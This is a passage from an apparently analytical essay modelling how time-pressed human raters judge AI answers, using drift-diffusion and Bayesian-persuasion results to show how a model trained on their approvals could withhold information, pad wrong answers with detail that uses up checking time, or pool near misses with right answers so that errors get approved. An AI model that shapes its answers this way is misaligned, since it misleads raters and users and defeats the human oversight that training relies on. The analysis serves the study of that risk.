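In the last row, the rater with a cost of attention approves everything unread, including every wrong answer. The rater with a time limit has no reason to stop reading. When a model is right 90% of the time, the total uncertainty about an answer is 0.325 units, just below her limit, so she can catch every error in the ideal case where she can ask for exactly the facts she needs. The earlier result that trusted models escape scrutiny therefore depends on attention having a cost.

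Laboratory evidence favours a cost of attention when there is no time limit. In the ball-counting experiments, accuracy rose with the reward, and Dean notes that this rules out a fixed limit on information. But the students could take as long as they liked, so the result doesn't show what happens when time runs out.

A cost per unit of attention suits piece-rate work, where a rater who finishes early can start the next task, while a ceiling on attention suits a fixed timer only if she gains nothing by finishing early. Some paid raters face both. If a task pays the same whether it takes three minutes or ten, each extra minute lowers the rater's hourly pay, and a timer also limits how long she can spend.

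### Evidence that builds up

A timer limits seconds, so predicting its effect requires some account of what a rater learns in each second. The usual one in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies a simple version to choices between two options:

1. The person first spends a fixed time taking in the options, and gathers no evidence about which is better.
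2. A running total then starts at zero. It moves towards the better option by an average of u per second, where u is the difference in value between the two. Random noise pushes it both ways, and after t seconds the noise typically amounts to about √t.
3. When the total reaches a barrier at +a, she picks A. If it reaches −a first, she picks B.

These steps lead to two formulas, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows:

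P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² when u = 0

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 2au as the difference in scores. The barrier therefore does the work that 1/κ did before. A cautious rater sets it high and takes longer. If A is better and u is 0.2, then:

| Barrier a | Picks the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 73% | 5.8 seconds |
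| 5 | 88% | 19 seconds |
| 10 | 98% | 48 seconds |

With the barrier at 5, a rater takes about 5 seconds to choose between two answers when the difference is large (u = 1) and 25 seconds when they are equally good. A rater who waits until she feels sure therefore spends the most time on the pairs where her choice matters least. The model fits people who decide for themselves when to stop, such as the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study.

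### When the timer decides

Now suppose there are no barriers. The rater gathers evidence for T seconds, the timer goes off, and she picks whichever answer the total favours. The evidence has grown in proportion to T but the noise only in proportion to √T, so

accuracy after T seconds = Φ(d√T)

Here d is the signal-to-noise rate, which measures how quickly evidence stands out from noise, and Φ is the normal distribution function. When d is 0.2, accuracy is 67% at 5 seconds, 86% at 30 and 99% at 120, so most of the gain comes in the first 30 seconds.

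Spending the same time on every comparison is also inefficient. The rater with barriers at 5 was right 88% of the time after an average of 19 seconds. A rater who always stops at the same moment needs 35 seconds per comparison to match that accuracy, because some of that time goes to comparisons that were already clear.

The calculation so far leaves out reading time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that researchers often treat the initial period as constant for images, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text. If reading takes R seconds and evidence arrives only afterwards, accuracy is 50% until R and Φ(d√(T − R)) after that. The table uses the earlier figure of 252 seconds for reading two 500-word answers, with illustrative d values of 0.2 for a fairly visible flaw and 0.05 for a subtle one.

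| Timer | Left after reading | Accuracy, visible flaw | Accuracy, subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 48 seconds | 92% | 64% |
| 10 minutes | 348 seconds | Over 99% | 82% |
| 20 minutes | 948 seconds | Over 99% | 94% |

The jump between four and five minutes is too sharp, since people pick up some evidence as they read and can skim when they are short of time. But losing a minute can do far more harm when it cuts into the time for checking. Five minutes is enough for a rater to catch a visible flaw, but with the same time a rater does little better than chance on a subtle one.

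### Why quick verdicts are often the better ones

The deadline formula implies that more time makes a rater more accurate, yet in many experiments people's slower choices are wrong more often. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show how both can be true. If someone else makes a person decide later, she has more information and chooses more accurately. If she chooses when to stop, she stops early when the evidence happens to be clear, which is more often the case with easy problems. Her slower choices therefore tend to be on harder problems, where she is more likely to be wrong.

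Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, later decisions are less accurate if the barriers fall over time, more accurate if they rise, and equally accurate if they stay level. Level barriers are best for someone who knows how much better one option is but not which one. She attributes a long stretch without a clear lead to noise and carries on as if she had just started. A rater usually doesn't know how much the answers differ in quality. For her, a long stretch without a lead suggests that they are about equally good, so she should settle for weaker evidence, and her barriers eventually shrink towards zero.

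Fudenberg and colleagues tested this idea on data from 39 people who chose between pairs of snacks after three hours without eating. Barriers that fall over time fitted significantly better than constant ones for 36 of the 39. The raw timings are weaker evidence, because only 12 people showed a significant difference in speed between right and wrong choices, though all 12 were faster when they were right. The choices took a few seconds and were between familiar foods, so applying the result to long answers is an extrapolation.

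The pattern can reverse between people. A rater who puts a very high value on her time sets low barriers, which makes her faster and less accurate than her colleagues. An employer who discards each rater's fastest verdicts may therefore lose some of the best ones, even though the fastest raters may well be the worst.

Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost of time can vary freely from moment to moment, almost any pattern of barriers is optimal for some cost. The model therefore makes testable predictions only once that cost is specified. A flat fee per task helps because it makes each minute cost about the same.

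### From seconds to a price per unit

If time is what a rater really pays with, is a price per unit of information still a fair description? Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, answer this for a question with two possible answers. A rater who gathers evidence second by second and stops when she likes behaves exactly as if she had bought a certain amount of information in advance. The price list depends on what a second costs her. If every second costs the same and she starts at even odds, the average time she needs to become sure to degree q is

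(1 / 2d²) × (2q − 1) × ln [q / (1 − q)]

With d at 0.2 and q at 88%, this gives the same 19 seconds as before. This cost function differs from mutual information. Going from 98% to 99.9% certainty takes 84% more time but only 15% more information, and complete certainty would take forever. To get the mutual-information cost, Morris and Strack have to assume that each second costs less as the rater grows more sure. By the time she is 98% sure, a second must cost about 8% of what it did at the start. They think this might describe mental effort but find it less natural for physically gathering information. It certainly doesn't describe a piece-rate worker, for whom each second costs the same.

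With a constant cost per second, accuracy also rises more slowly with the reward than it does with a mutual-information cost, which brings the prediction closer to the ball-counting data. Starting from the students' accuracy for 5 points, a constant cost per second predicts 98% accuracy for 95 points, while a mutual-information cost predicts almost no mistakes. The students' actual accuracy was 75%, so most of the gap remains.

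Hébert and Woodford (2019), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, let the rater also choose what to look for at each moment. She can take in only so much per second, and each second of delay costs the same. Under some further technical conditions, her choices match those of a rater who pays a price per unit, and the price is

κ = cost of one second ÷ most information she can take in per second

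A rater who could earn $14 an hour gives up about 0.39 cents for each second she spends reading. If she can take in at most 0.01 units a second, κ is 39 cents per unit. If dense writing halves that rate, κ doubles to 78 cents. Raising the fee per task would also raise κ, because each minute of reading would then cost her more in lost pay. Higher piece rates could therefore make raters less careful, unless the extra pay also gives them more reason to protect their jobs.

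Hébert and Woodford show that a limit on how fast a rater takes in information can be treated as a cost of attention. Their result doesn't cover a time limit, because their rater always decides for herself when to stop.

### Reading everything or nothing

So far the rater has adjusted her attention by degrees. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) uses a cruder model, in which the receiver chooses only the probability that she sees the sender's message. If she sees it, she takes in all of it. Otherwise she acts on what she already believed. When the cost of effort is proportional to that probability, she sets the probability to either zero or one.

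Suppose a rater can always find out whether an answer is right by reading it, at a cost of 0.25, where a correct verdict is worth 1. If the model is right 70% of the time, reading raises her chance of a correct verdict by 0.3, so she reads. If the model improves to 80%, reading adds only 0.2, so she stops. A fixed cost like this suits actions that are hard to do partway, such as opening a cited paper. It also suits the contractor who told Cox about ignoring the answers and choosing at random. It fits less well when a rater skims for a particular fact, because the setup doesn't let her choose which part of the message to see.

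A rater can also skip the reading, pick an answer by a surface cue such as length, and go on to the next task. This can be sensible when time spent on one decision delays later ones. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Vul and others on this situation, which found that the best number of observations was one under a range of conditions.

Suppose the longer answer is better 70% of the time. Using the same reading time as before, a rater who ignores length needs 259 seconds to reach 70% accuracy when the flaw is visible, and just over six minutes when it is subtle. With a five-minute limit and subtle flaws, picking the longer answer is therefore right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for careful reading. A rater could do better still by using both methods, but reading takes the whole five minutes, while comparing lengths takes a few seconds.

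### How to tell the models apart

The most useful experiment would randomly assign raters different time limits and measure how often they are right. The limits must be random because, when raters choose how long to take, the selection that Fudenberg and colleagues describe could make extra time look harmful.

| Model | Effect of a longer limit | Where errors fall | Does she stop early? |
|---|---|---|---|
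| Price per unit | None beyond the time she would choose anyway | Towards her default | Yes |
| Capacity limit | Accuracy keeps rising until she knows enough | On whatever she had no room for | No, if more would help |
| All-or-nothing effort | A jump once reading is possible and worth it | On answers she didn't read | At once, if she doesn't read |
| Accumulated evidence | Large at first, then smaller | At random, mostly on close pairs | When she feels sure |
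| Single cue | None | Wherever the cue misleads | Within seconds |

Errors that follow a cue don't prove that a rater uses only that cue. Someone who weighs evidence properly should still favor longer answers somewhat if they are usually better. In the drift-diffusion model, this gives the longer answer a head start. With the same 70% cue, d at 0.2 and no reading time, a rater who combines length with the evidence picks a longer but worse answer 69% of the time after 5 seconds, 24% after 30 seconds and 2% after 120. A rater who goes by length alone picks it every time, at every time limit. We can therefore distinguish the two by checking whether the cue loses influence as the limit grows.

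The difference matters when developers pool several verdicts. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five judge by length, they make the same errors, so the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Average accuracy can also hide raters who don't read. Suppose a pool of raters is right 80% of the time on comparisons with known answers. If every rater is 80% accurate, about 11% of them will get ten comparisons in a row right. If 60% of the raters read everything and never err while the rest guess, about 60% will get all ten right. Ten known answers per rater would be enough to tell these two pools apart.

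A rater's confidence may build gradually, or it may jump when she finds one decisive error. Hébert and Woodford show that these two processes can produce the same choices but different patterns of decision times, so response times can help distinguish between them.

Evidence on early stopping is mixed. The lawyers took a median of about two minutes when they could have taken 20, which suggests that they stopped because of a cost of attention rather than a time limit. But in the union's survey, more than half of the workers with estimated times felt that these were often too short, which suggests that the limit did constrain them.

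### Which model fits which rater?

Paid raters on a timer are best modelled as accumulating evidence in the time left after reading, and stopping when they are sure enough or the timer goes off. This model accounts for both the lawyers who finished early and the workers who ran out of time. It also separates the length of the answers, the difficulty of seeing the flaw and how much the rater cares, which κ combines into one number. When the timer is shorter than the reading time, it is more realistic to assume that raters rely on a single cue. κ, the cost per unit of attention, is still a useful shorthand for one type of task, but it has to be re-estimated whenever the timer, the length of the answers or the AI model's track record changes.

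Unpaid voters have no timer, so a ceiling on attention makes little sense for them. They also gain little from a correct vote and can leave whenever they like. They probably either make the effort to read the answers or make none and vote on a surface cue. Some visitors want the answer to their question, so they have a reason to read. Others are just curious to see two models side by side. If so, a log of voting times should show a cluster of votes within a few seconds and a separate, slower group. The size of the fast cluster would be a rough estimate of how many people vote without reading.

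## What should a sender show someone who pays to read?

The sender's best rule in the basic persuasion model wins approval for 60% of answers, but it leaves the rater no better off than if she rejected every answer unread. If reading takes her even a little effort, she will reject them all unread, and the sender's approvals will fall to zero. The sender therefore has to make reading worth the effort.

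Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, work out how a sender should do this. Their game has four steps:

1. The sender commits to a signal, which is a rule linking what the rater will see to how good the answer is.
2. The rater, who knows the rule, decides how closely to read.
3. She reads and forms an impression, which may be mistaken.
4. She approves or rejects.

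The rater's attention cost is κ times the mutual information between the signal and her impression. Here the cost comes from taking in what the sender shows her, rather than from finding out whether the answer is right, as in the earlier sections. Anything irrelevant in the signal adds to the cost if she keeps track of it.

Only the rater spends effort on reading, so even a sender that wants exactly the verdicts she wants would like her to read more closely than she chooses to.

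### A sender that wants correct verdicts

Bloedel and Segal find that a sender who shares the receiver's interests should usually withhold some information. The sender should reveal everything about low-stakes cases but lump together those with intermediate or high stakes.

To see why, suppose κ is 1 and an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. A correct verdict is worth 2 on half of the questions and 6 on the other half. If the signal shows both the stake and whether the answer is right, the choice rule from the third section gives an error rate of 12% when the stake is 2 and 0.2% when it is 6. If the signal shows only whether the answer is right, the rater reads every signal as carefully as the average stake of 4 warrants, and her error rate is 1.8% on all questions.

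| Stakes on the two kinds of question | Average loss from errors, stakes shown | Average loss from errors, stakes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.127 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 and 6 | 0.031 | 0.138 |

In the top row, hiding the stakes raises her attention from 0.50 to 0.60 units. She takes more care with the medium cases and loses very little accuracy on the important ones. She doesn't benefit from this herself, because the extra effort outweighs what she gains from better verdicts. In the bottom row, hiding the stakes makes her careless about the important cases, because the trivial ones lower the average stakes. For the same reason, the sender can't simply tell her what to do. A bare recommendation covers both trivial and important cases, so she sometimes ignores it.

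An aligned sender has no reason to hide anything from a rater whose attention has a fixed limit. The slides for *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) give a short proof. Using attention within that limit is no burden to the rater, so she already uses it the way she and the sender would both choose. She can ignore whatever doesn't help, so more information can only widen her options. The slides also show that full disclosure is best when there are only two possible states, such as right and wrong with the same stakes every time. An aligned sender gains from withholding information only if the rater decides how much to read and has several kinds of case to divide her attention between.

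Even an aligned sender needs to commit to its rule. Otherwise, it would exaggerate the stakes to get more attention, and the rater would learn to discount what it told her. Bloedel and Segal show that the sender could then convey, at most, which action is better.

### A sender that wants approval

According to Bloedel and Segal, a sender that cares only about approval does best by sending detailed messages. The detail is about the cases where the sender and the rater disagree, which here are the wrong answers, and it makes the rater more likely to make mistakes.

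Accurate detail about wrong answers can help a sender get them approved. With the model that is right 30% of the time and κ at 0.5, the rater gains 1 by approving a right answer. She loses 0.1 by approving a near miss and 1.9 by approving a badly wrong answer. Each kind makes up half of the wrong answers, so her average loss from approving a wrong answer is 1, as before.

| What the signal lets her tell apart | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved (share of all answers) |
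|---|---|---|
| Right from wrong | 24% | 3% |
| Right, near miss and badly wrong | 35% | 11% |
| Badly wrong from everything else | 39% | 21% |

When the rater can see only that an answer is wrong, she treats approving any wrong answer as a loss of 1, and she approves 4% of them. When the signal also shows how wrong the answer is, she takes little care over near misses and approves 31% of those, even though nothing she has read is false. She is still better off, because the extra mistakes do her little harm and she approves more of the right answers.

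The sender wins even more approvals by giving near misses the same message as right answers, and no other rule wins more. The rater is then worse off than under either of the other two rules. Economists call this pattern upper censorship. The signal reveals the low states exactly and gives all states above some threshold the same message.

Even this rule reveals more than the sender would like. If reading took no effort, the sender could mix 40% of the badly wrong answers in with the rest and get 79% of all answers approved, and well over half of those would be wrong. But because reading does take effort, a rater who expects to learn so little from the signal won't read it. Bloedel and Segal find that disclosure tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort, whether or not the two parties' interests are aligned.

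The near misses matter because the rater and the developer may weigh them differently. Google's guidelines treated the wrong film year in the answer about Michael Jackson as minor, so a rater following them would call it a near miss, but someone who relies on the date would not. A model trained on the rater's approvals learns to make the errors that matter least to the rater, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter least to users.

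Mutual information depends only on which cases a signal separates, not on how the signal looks. Under other measures of attention effort, the sender's "language" matters as well. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of a retailer that changes only the colour or font of a product description. The results above therefore concern what a justification reveals and don't show whether a bulleted list works better than a paragraph.

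### Hiding differences among good answers

In Dall'Ara's all-or-nothing model of reading, the receiver also knows how burdensome she finds effort and how good an answer must be for her to approve it. The sender knows neither, and so has to pick one signal for a whole population of raters.

Upper censorship is again the best rule if the raters' standards cluster around a single peak. Under this rule, the sender describes weak answers accurately and makes all the better ones look alike.

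In a simplified version, the sender knows the rater's standard. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rater approves an answer only if she expects its quality to be at least 0.7. She would approve 30% of answers if she could see each one's quality. If reading takes no effort, the sender gives every answer above 0.4 the same message. Their average quality is 0.7, so the rater approves all of them, which is 60% of the total.

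But she gains nothing from reading that message, since on average the answers she approves are only just worth approving. If reading costs her 0.03, the sender has to raise the bar until

(share of answers she approves) × (their average quality − 0.7) = 0.03

This happens when the sender pools everything above 0.53. The receiver then reads and approves 47% of answers. Dall'Ara proves more generally that, in equilibrium, an upper censorship gives the receiver more information when reading takes a little effort than when it takes none.

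This signal still hides the difference between an answer of quality 0.55 and one of 0.95. That does limited harm when a rater only approves or rejects answers, but a rater who has to choose between two fairly good answers needs to know that difference.

The model also predicts that very lenient and very strict raters won't read the justification. A very lenient rater will probably approve anyway and a very strict one will probably reject, so both have little to gain from reading. Information is most useful to a rater whose standard is close to the average quality of the answers. Asking each rater how strict she is and tailoring the justification to her reply wouldn't help the sender. Dall'Ara shows that, for any such menu of signals, a single signal leads each type of rater to the same choices she would make under the menu.

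### A rater who can check for herself

So far the rater has learned only what the sender shows her, but a real rater can also look things up. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018), taking in the sender's information is now free, but the receiver can then acquire more information on her own at a cost of κ per unit.

After reading the justification, this rater behaves like the one in the third section. She checks only if her belief that the answer is right lies between the thresholds 1 − γ and γ.

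If the model is again right 30% of the time and κ is 1, then γ is 73%. Under the sender's old rule, 60% of answers look clean and half of those are right. If the sender keeps that rule, the rater now checks every clean-looking answer. Half of the time she ends up 73% sure that it is right and approves it, and otherwise she rejects it. She therefore approves only 30% of all answers.

The sender can do better by letting 16% of the wrong answers look clean instead of 43%, which makes a clean-looking answer 73% likely to be right. Then 0.3 / 0.73 = 41% of answers look clean, and the reader approves all of them without checking.

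Matysková proves that this works generally. The sender can lead the receiver directly, at no cost, to any beliefs she would reach by checking, and she would then act the same way, so the sender never needs her to check. *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition* (Matyskova and Montes, 2023) extends the result to a wider class of costs.

Being able to check protects the rater even though she never does it. With κ at 1, she approves wrong answers in 11% of all cases, compared with 30% if checking were impossible. So even if a developer sees that raters almost never open a source, being able to open it may still matter.

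When attention requires more effort, the effects in the two models are opposite. The approvals below are for the 30% model, with the sender using its best rule each time. The figures in brackets show the share of all answers that are wrong but approved.

| κ | She pays to read the justification | She reads it free but pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (30%) | 30% (0%) |
| 0.25 | 32% (7%) | 31% (1%) |
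| 0.5 | 24% (3%) | 34% (4%) |
| 1 | 7% (2%) | 41% (11%) |
| 2 | 0% (0%) | 48% (18%) |
| Too high to read or check at all | 0% (0%) | 60% (30%) |

When reading takes a lot of effort, the sender has to be more informative to get read at all, and with κ at 0.5 or 1 it does best by revealing everything. It can be less informative when checking takes a lot of effort. A sender that could choose how much effort each takes would make its justifications easy to read and hard to check. Linhares and Monte (2025) study a related choice in *Strategic Obfuscation*, where a firm sets how much effort it takes to process its product information.

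A tight time limit raises both costs, so it could increase or decrease disclosure overall. For long answers, the cost of checking probably matters more, since a five-minute timer leaves little time for it. The zeros in the reading column also depend on the reader being able to reject everything. In a comparison, she has to pick one of the answers, whether or not she has read it.

The 30% model is also unusually weak. When a model is right more than half the time, a rater who can't check its answers will approve them with no justification, so the sender has no reason to reveal anything. Letting her check changes this only slightly. If the model is right 70% of the time and κ is 1, the sender has to raise her belief that an answer is right from 70% to 73% before she will approve it unchecked. Exposing one in seven of the model's wrong answers is enough, and she then approves every other answer,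 right or wrong. If κ is 2, the sender needn't expose any.

This protection fails if clean-looking answers become less reliable and the rater doesn't notice, which she won't if she never checks. If training gradually raised the share of wrong answers that look clean from 16% to 40%, she should start checking, but she would have seen no evidence that she should.

The result also depends on the receiver being able to choose exactly how certain to become. A quick web search is less flexible. Matysková also considers a check that takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed accuracy, and in that case the sender may want the receiver to use it. Suppose a check gives the right verdict 80% of the time and takes effort equivalent to 0.05, where a correct verdict is worth 1. The sender could make clean-looking answers 75% likely to be right, which is enough to stop her checking, and get 40% of all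 answers approved. It gets slightly more, 41.5%, by leaving her unsure about nine answers in ten and letting her check those. Because one in five of the wrong answers she checks will pass, wrong answers approved rise from 10% of all answers to 16%, even though she checks more.

Making flexible checking easier never hurts the receiver when there are only two actions and two states, but it can when there are more actions. In one of Matysková's examples, the receiver has a safe middle option as well as two risky ones. If she can't check, the sender gives her fairly strong evidence to get her to choose the risky option it likes best. If she can check with moderate effort, persuading her to choose that option takes more evidence than is worthwhile for the sender. It settles for the middle option and shows her less, and her expected payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.83. A rating form with a "partly correct"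 button might similarly lead an AI model to show the rater less, depending on how the reward model scored that button.

### Two senders competing

If one of two answers tells a rater too little, she can turn to the other. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2019) shows that having this option can completely change the outcome.

The starting point is a result for a single sender in Wei (2021), *Persuasion under costly learning*. The receiver can ignore part of what the sender shows her. Reading takes effort, equal to k times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading, averaged over what she might read. She always ends up knowing less than she would have chosen to learn under full disclosure. For the 30% model, with k at 0.5 and the usual threshold of 50%, full disclosure would lead her to learn everything and approve 30% of answers,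 all of them right. The sender's best signal instead leaves her with a belief of either 70% or 7%, so she approves 37% of answers, and three in ten of those are wrong. She reads everything the sender shows her, because the sender has already removed what she would have skipped.

Jain and Whitmeyer add a second sender. Each knows that its answer is right with probability μ, independently of the other's, and each wants to be picked. The rater reads about one answer, then decides whether to read about the other as well. Both senders disclosing everything is an equilibrium if k is above ½ and

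1/(4k) ≤ μ ≤ 1 − 1/(4k)

When μ is 0.3, this means k must be at least 0.83. Competition therefore produces full disclosure only when attention is costly enough.

When reading takes a lot of effort, the reader examines only one of the answers. With k at 1, she reads about one answer until she thinks it is either 55% or 5% likely to be right. At 55% she picks it, and at 5% she picks the other one unread. This gets her a right answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 30% for picking at random. The sender she reads gains nothing by holding something back, because she could have read about the other answer instead and chosen just as well.

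When reading takes no effort, this no longer works. A sender gains by never letting a wrong answer look certainly wrong, because if its answer looks 1% likely to be right and the rival's is plainly wrong, the rater picks the 1% answer. Both senders therefore blur their signals, and in one equilibrium the probability she gives to each answer being right can fall anywhere between 0% and 60%. Although she reads everything, she gets a right answer only 40% of the time, slightly less often than a rater for whom reading takes effort. That second rater is still worse off overall once her effort is counted.

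Jain and Whitmeyer also find that, at every level of k, there is an equilibrium in which neither sender shows anything. The rater expects to learn nothing and doesn't look, so neither sender gains by showing more. So competition makes full disclosure possible but doesn't guarantee it. Persson (2017) is more pessimistic. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, firms competing for attention supply so much information that consumers end up knowing less. In the same way, two long answers could plausibly overload a rater who has only five minutes.

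### When one model writes both answers

In much of the training described so far, the same model writes both answers. Its weights determine a single disclosure rule for both, so the rater isn't comparing a sender that withholds information with a rival that discloses it. The model also wins every comparison, because the rater can only pick one of its answers.

A model's habits still compete with each other, in a sense. Suppose half of its answers show their working and half don't. If raters prefer the answers with working, training makes showing it more common. Each habit is then roughly in the position of one of Jain and Whitmeyer's senders, since it survives when raters prefer it to the alternatives the model also produces.

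But the pressure in favour of disclosure is weak. In the full-disclosure equilibrium, a sender that withholds information is still picked as often as before. Raters' choices would therefore not correct a model that began to drift away from full disclosure during training. As withholding became more common, more comparisons would contain two answers with the same gaps, and the rater could no longer fill the gaps in one by reading the other.

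The assumption that the answers are independent also fails. A model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the two answers were independent and each had a 30% chance of being right, exactly one would be right in 42% of comparisons. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 8%. Reading one answer in full would raise a rater's chance of picking a right one from 30% to 51% if the answers were independent, but only to 34% with that correlation. For so small a gain, many raters wouldn't read at all, and the model could withhold information without losing votes.

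Sites like LMArena, where two different models answer the same prompt, are closer to what Jain and Whitmeyer describe. The models usually come from separate developers, each with its own disclosure rule and something to gain from winning. The models' errors are still correlated, since a hard question tends to be hard for both, but probably less so than the errors in two answers from one model. The condition that attention take effort surely holds for unpaid voters. But if many of them vote without reading either answer, neither developer gains anything by having its model disclose more.

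## Does hurry favour brief, confident, easily checked claims?

A rater with a few minutes for two long answers can't check most of what they contain. It seems to follow that training on her choices will produce brief, confident answers made of facts she can confirm at a glance, and that evidence which takes longer to check will disappear. But this hypothesis combines four claims, and each depends on a different premise about raters:

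- Hurry rewards shorter justifications. For this, raters must either read most of the text or hold unread text against an answer.
- Hurry rewards a more confident tone. Raters must take confidence as a sign of accuracy and seldom discover when it was misplaced.
- Hurry rewards claims that a rater can check in seconds. Raters must spend some of their time checking, and must prefer checks that fit into it.
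- Hurry lowers the reward for verifiable detail. Raters must give no credit for detail they haven't checked.

Hurry can favour some of brevity, confidence and ease of checking without favouring all three. For example, if raters are impressed by detail they haven't read, they will reward long, detailed justifications while still falling for a confident tone.

### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose a rater has to approve or reject an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Her first impression, from the tone and layout, is correct 62% of the time however long she has. She can also check the detail. Reading it takes 40 seconds, enough for about 160 words, and from then on her accuracy follows the deadline formula:

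accuracy after T seconds = Φ(0.15√(T − 40))

| Time limit | Impression only | Checking only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| 44 seconds | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| 60 seconds | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| 120 seconds | 62% | 91% | 92% |

A rater who must choose between trusting her impression and checking the detail does better to trust her impression when she has less than about 44 seconds. Training on her verdicts then rewards only how answers look, because she won't notice a corrected error in the detail but might approve of a tidier layout. With two minutes, she can check the detail and be right 91% of the time.

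The 44-second threshold depends mostly on the reading time. It would fall to 41 seconds if the rater's impression were correct only 55% of the time, and rise to 60 seconds if it were correct 75% of the time. The last column, which assumes that the two methods err independently, has no sharp threshold, because a rater who uses both gives her impression less weight as she gets more time to check.

The choice rule in Xing implies a similar shift. Suppose the worse of two answers has a surface advantage of 0.5 in log odds, and the better one is ahead by 2 in quality. The rater picks the worse answer 18% of the time at a β of 1, 50% at 0.25, and 62% at zero. This calculation holds the surface advantage fixed, although in the full theory the default also changes with the cost of attention. The rule implies that surface cues gain influence as attention falls, but it doesn't specify whether the cue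 is length, brevity or tone.

Her impression also won't stay 62% accurate. As training makes wrong answers look right too, it drifts towards a coin toss.

### When the sender sets the reading time

The example fixes the reading time at 40 seconds, but a model can write a longer or shorter justification. Suppose each answer's justification can take anywhere from ten seconds to five minutes to read. The rater goes by her impression whenever it is more accurate than checking in the time left.

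| Time needed to read | Right answer approved, 1-minute limit | Wrong answer approved, 1-minute limit | Right answer approved, 5-minute limit | Wrong answer approved, 5-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 86% | 14% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 40 seconds | 75% | 25% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 minute | 62% | 38% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 minutes | 62% | 38% | 88% | 12% |
| 5 minutes | 62% | 38% | 62% | 38% |

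A model benefits from leaving the rater time to check its answer when the answer is right, and from using up that time when it is wrong. Hurry therefore reduces the amount of padding a wrong answer needs, rather than favouring brevity in general. About 220 words are enough to stop the rater checking under a one-minute limit, compared with nearly 1,200 under a five-minute limit.

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones must make both the same length. Suppose the rater has one minute and starts out assuming an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, shortening its answers from a one-minute read to a ten-second read raises its approval rate by about 9 percentage points. If it is right 30% of the time, the same change lowers the rate by 9 points. Hurry would then favour short answers to questions the model usually gets right and long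 answers to questions it usually gets wrong.

A rater might also infer something from an answer's length. If only wrong answers were padded, she could reject anything she didn't have time to finish. *Modes of Communication*, by Dewatripont and Tirole (2005), explains why this defence can fail. They note that patent attorneys may cite large numbers of mildly relevant patents so that a time-pressed examiner won't focus on the closest ones. Citing very few would look suspicious, and the examiner doesn't know how many are needed.

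Dewatripont and Tirole sketch a game that fits a hurried rater well. She has time to read only one piece of information. Some right answers need one piece to support them, and others need two. The sender knows whether its answer is right, and when the answer is wrong, it sends two pieces so that she can't judge the answer from the text.

Suppose 70% of answers are right, half of those need two pieces, and every wrong answer is long. Then 35% of all answers are right and long, and 30% are wrong and long. A long answer is 54% likely to be right, so the rater approves it, and every wrong answer gets through. But if only 30% of the right answers need two pieces, a long answer is 41% likely to be right. She then rejects all the long answers, including the right ones that needed the space, and training on her verdicts would favour brevity.

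The effect of hurry on length therefore depends on how often a good answer needs a long justification. In mathematics or law it often does, so mistakes can go unnoticed in long answers. Simple factual questions rarely need much justification, so a rater can reasonably be suspicious of a long one.

### Cues in place of content

Dewatripont and Tirole give the example of a reader who has one minute to spend on a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. She could verify the proof in principle, but it gives her little help in practice, so she judges the author's ability and motives instead. Whether a justification counts as evidence depends partly on the reader's time, skill and interest, and on how well the author wrote it.

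In their model, the chance that the receiver understands is the sender's effort multiplied by the receiver's, so each has more reason to try when the other does. If reading becomes harder, both make less effort, and if getting started also takes some minimum effort, communication can stop altogether. This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that hurry reduces verifiable detail. Applying it to training requires care, because explaining doesn't tire a language model. The closest equivalent is that training won't improve explanations in ways that never change a rater's choice.

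The receiver's task matters too. Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish between receivers who only have to approve a proposal and those who have to understand it to carry it out. A rater can approve a proof she doesn't follow, but a student has to follow it to be able to reproduce it. Training on raters' verdicts may therefore fail to reward explanations that some users need.

They also let the sender provide a cue, meaning information about its own credibility rather than about the matter at hand. On average, the receiver in this part of the model wouldn't approve without understanding the message. A cue can change how much she reads in three ways. Take a rater who approves at 50%, and whose belief starts at 30%:

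| Cue moves her belief to | Effect on reading |
|---|---|
| 10% | She reads less, because the answer probably isn't worth the effort |
| 45% | She reads more, because reading is more likely to end in an approval |
| 60% | She approves without reading |

A favourable cue may make a rater read the content more closely rather than skip it, as long as the cue isn't strong enough to settle the matter. Dewatripont and Tirole cite psychological research that broadly fits this pattern. People give more weight to argument quality when an issue is personally relevant to them, and more to the source's expertise when it isn't. Distraction, which may resemble hurry, weakens the effect of strong arguments.

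However, the cues in their model are hard facts, such as a track record or an endorsement, and only a credible sender can produce favourable ones, whereas anyone can adopt a confident tone. The model explains why a busy rater would look for cues, but it assumes that the cues can't be faked.

### A listener with time for one check

A rater without time to read everything can still check one claim instead of relying on a cue. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask how a listener should use a single check when the speaker wants approval regardless of the facts.

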